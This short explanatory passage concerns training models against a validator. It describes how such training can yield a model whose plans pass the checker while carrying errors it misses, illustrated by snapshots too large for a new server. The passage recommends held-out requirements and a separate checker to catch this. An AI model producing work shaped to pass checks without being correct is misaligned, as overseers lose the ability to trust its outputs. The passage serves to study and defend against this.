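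Training against a validator can also make that validator less informative. The model learns to avoid the errors the validator detects, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the validator misses. If the validator didn't account for disk space in the table move, training could produce a model whose plans routinely include snapshots too large for the new server, and the validator would accept those plans. Researchers should therefore test the trained model with requirements, and preferably a separately written checker, that were not used in the reward.
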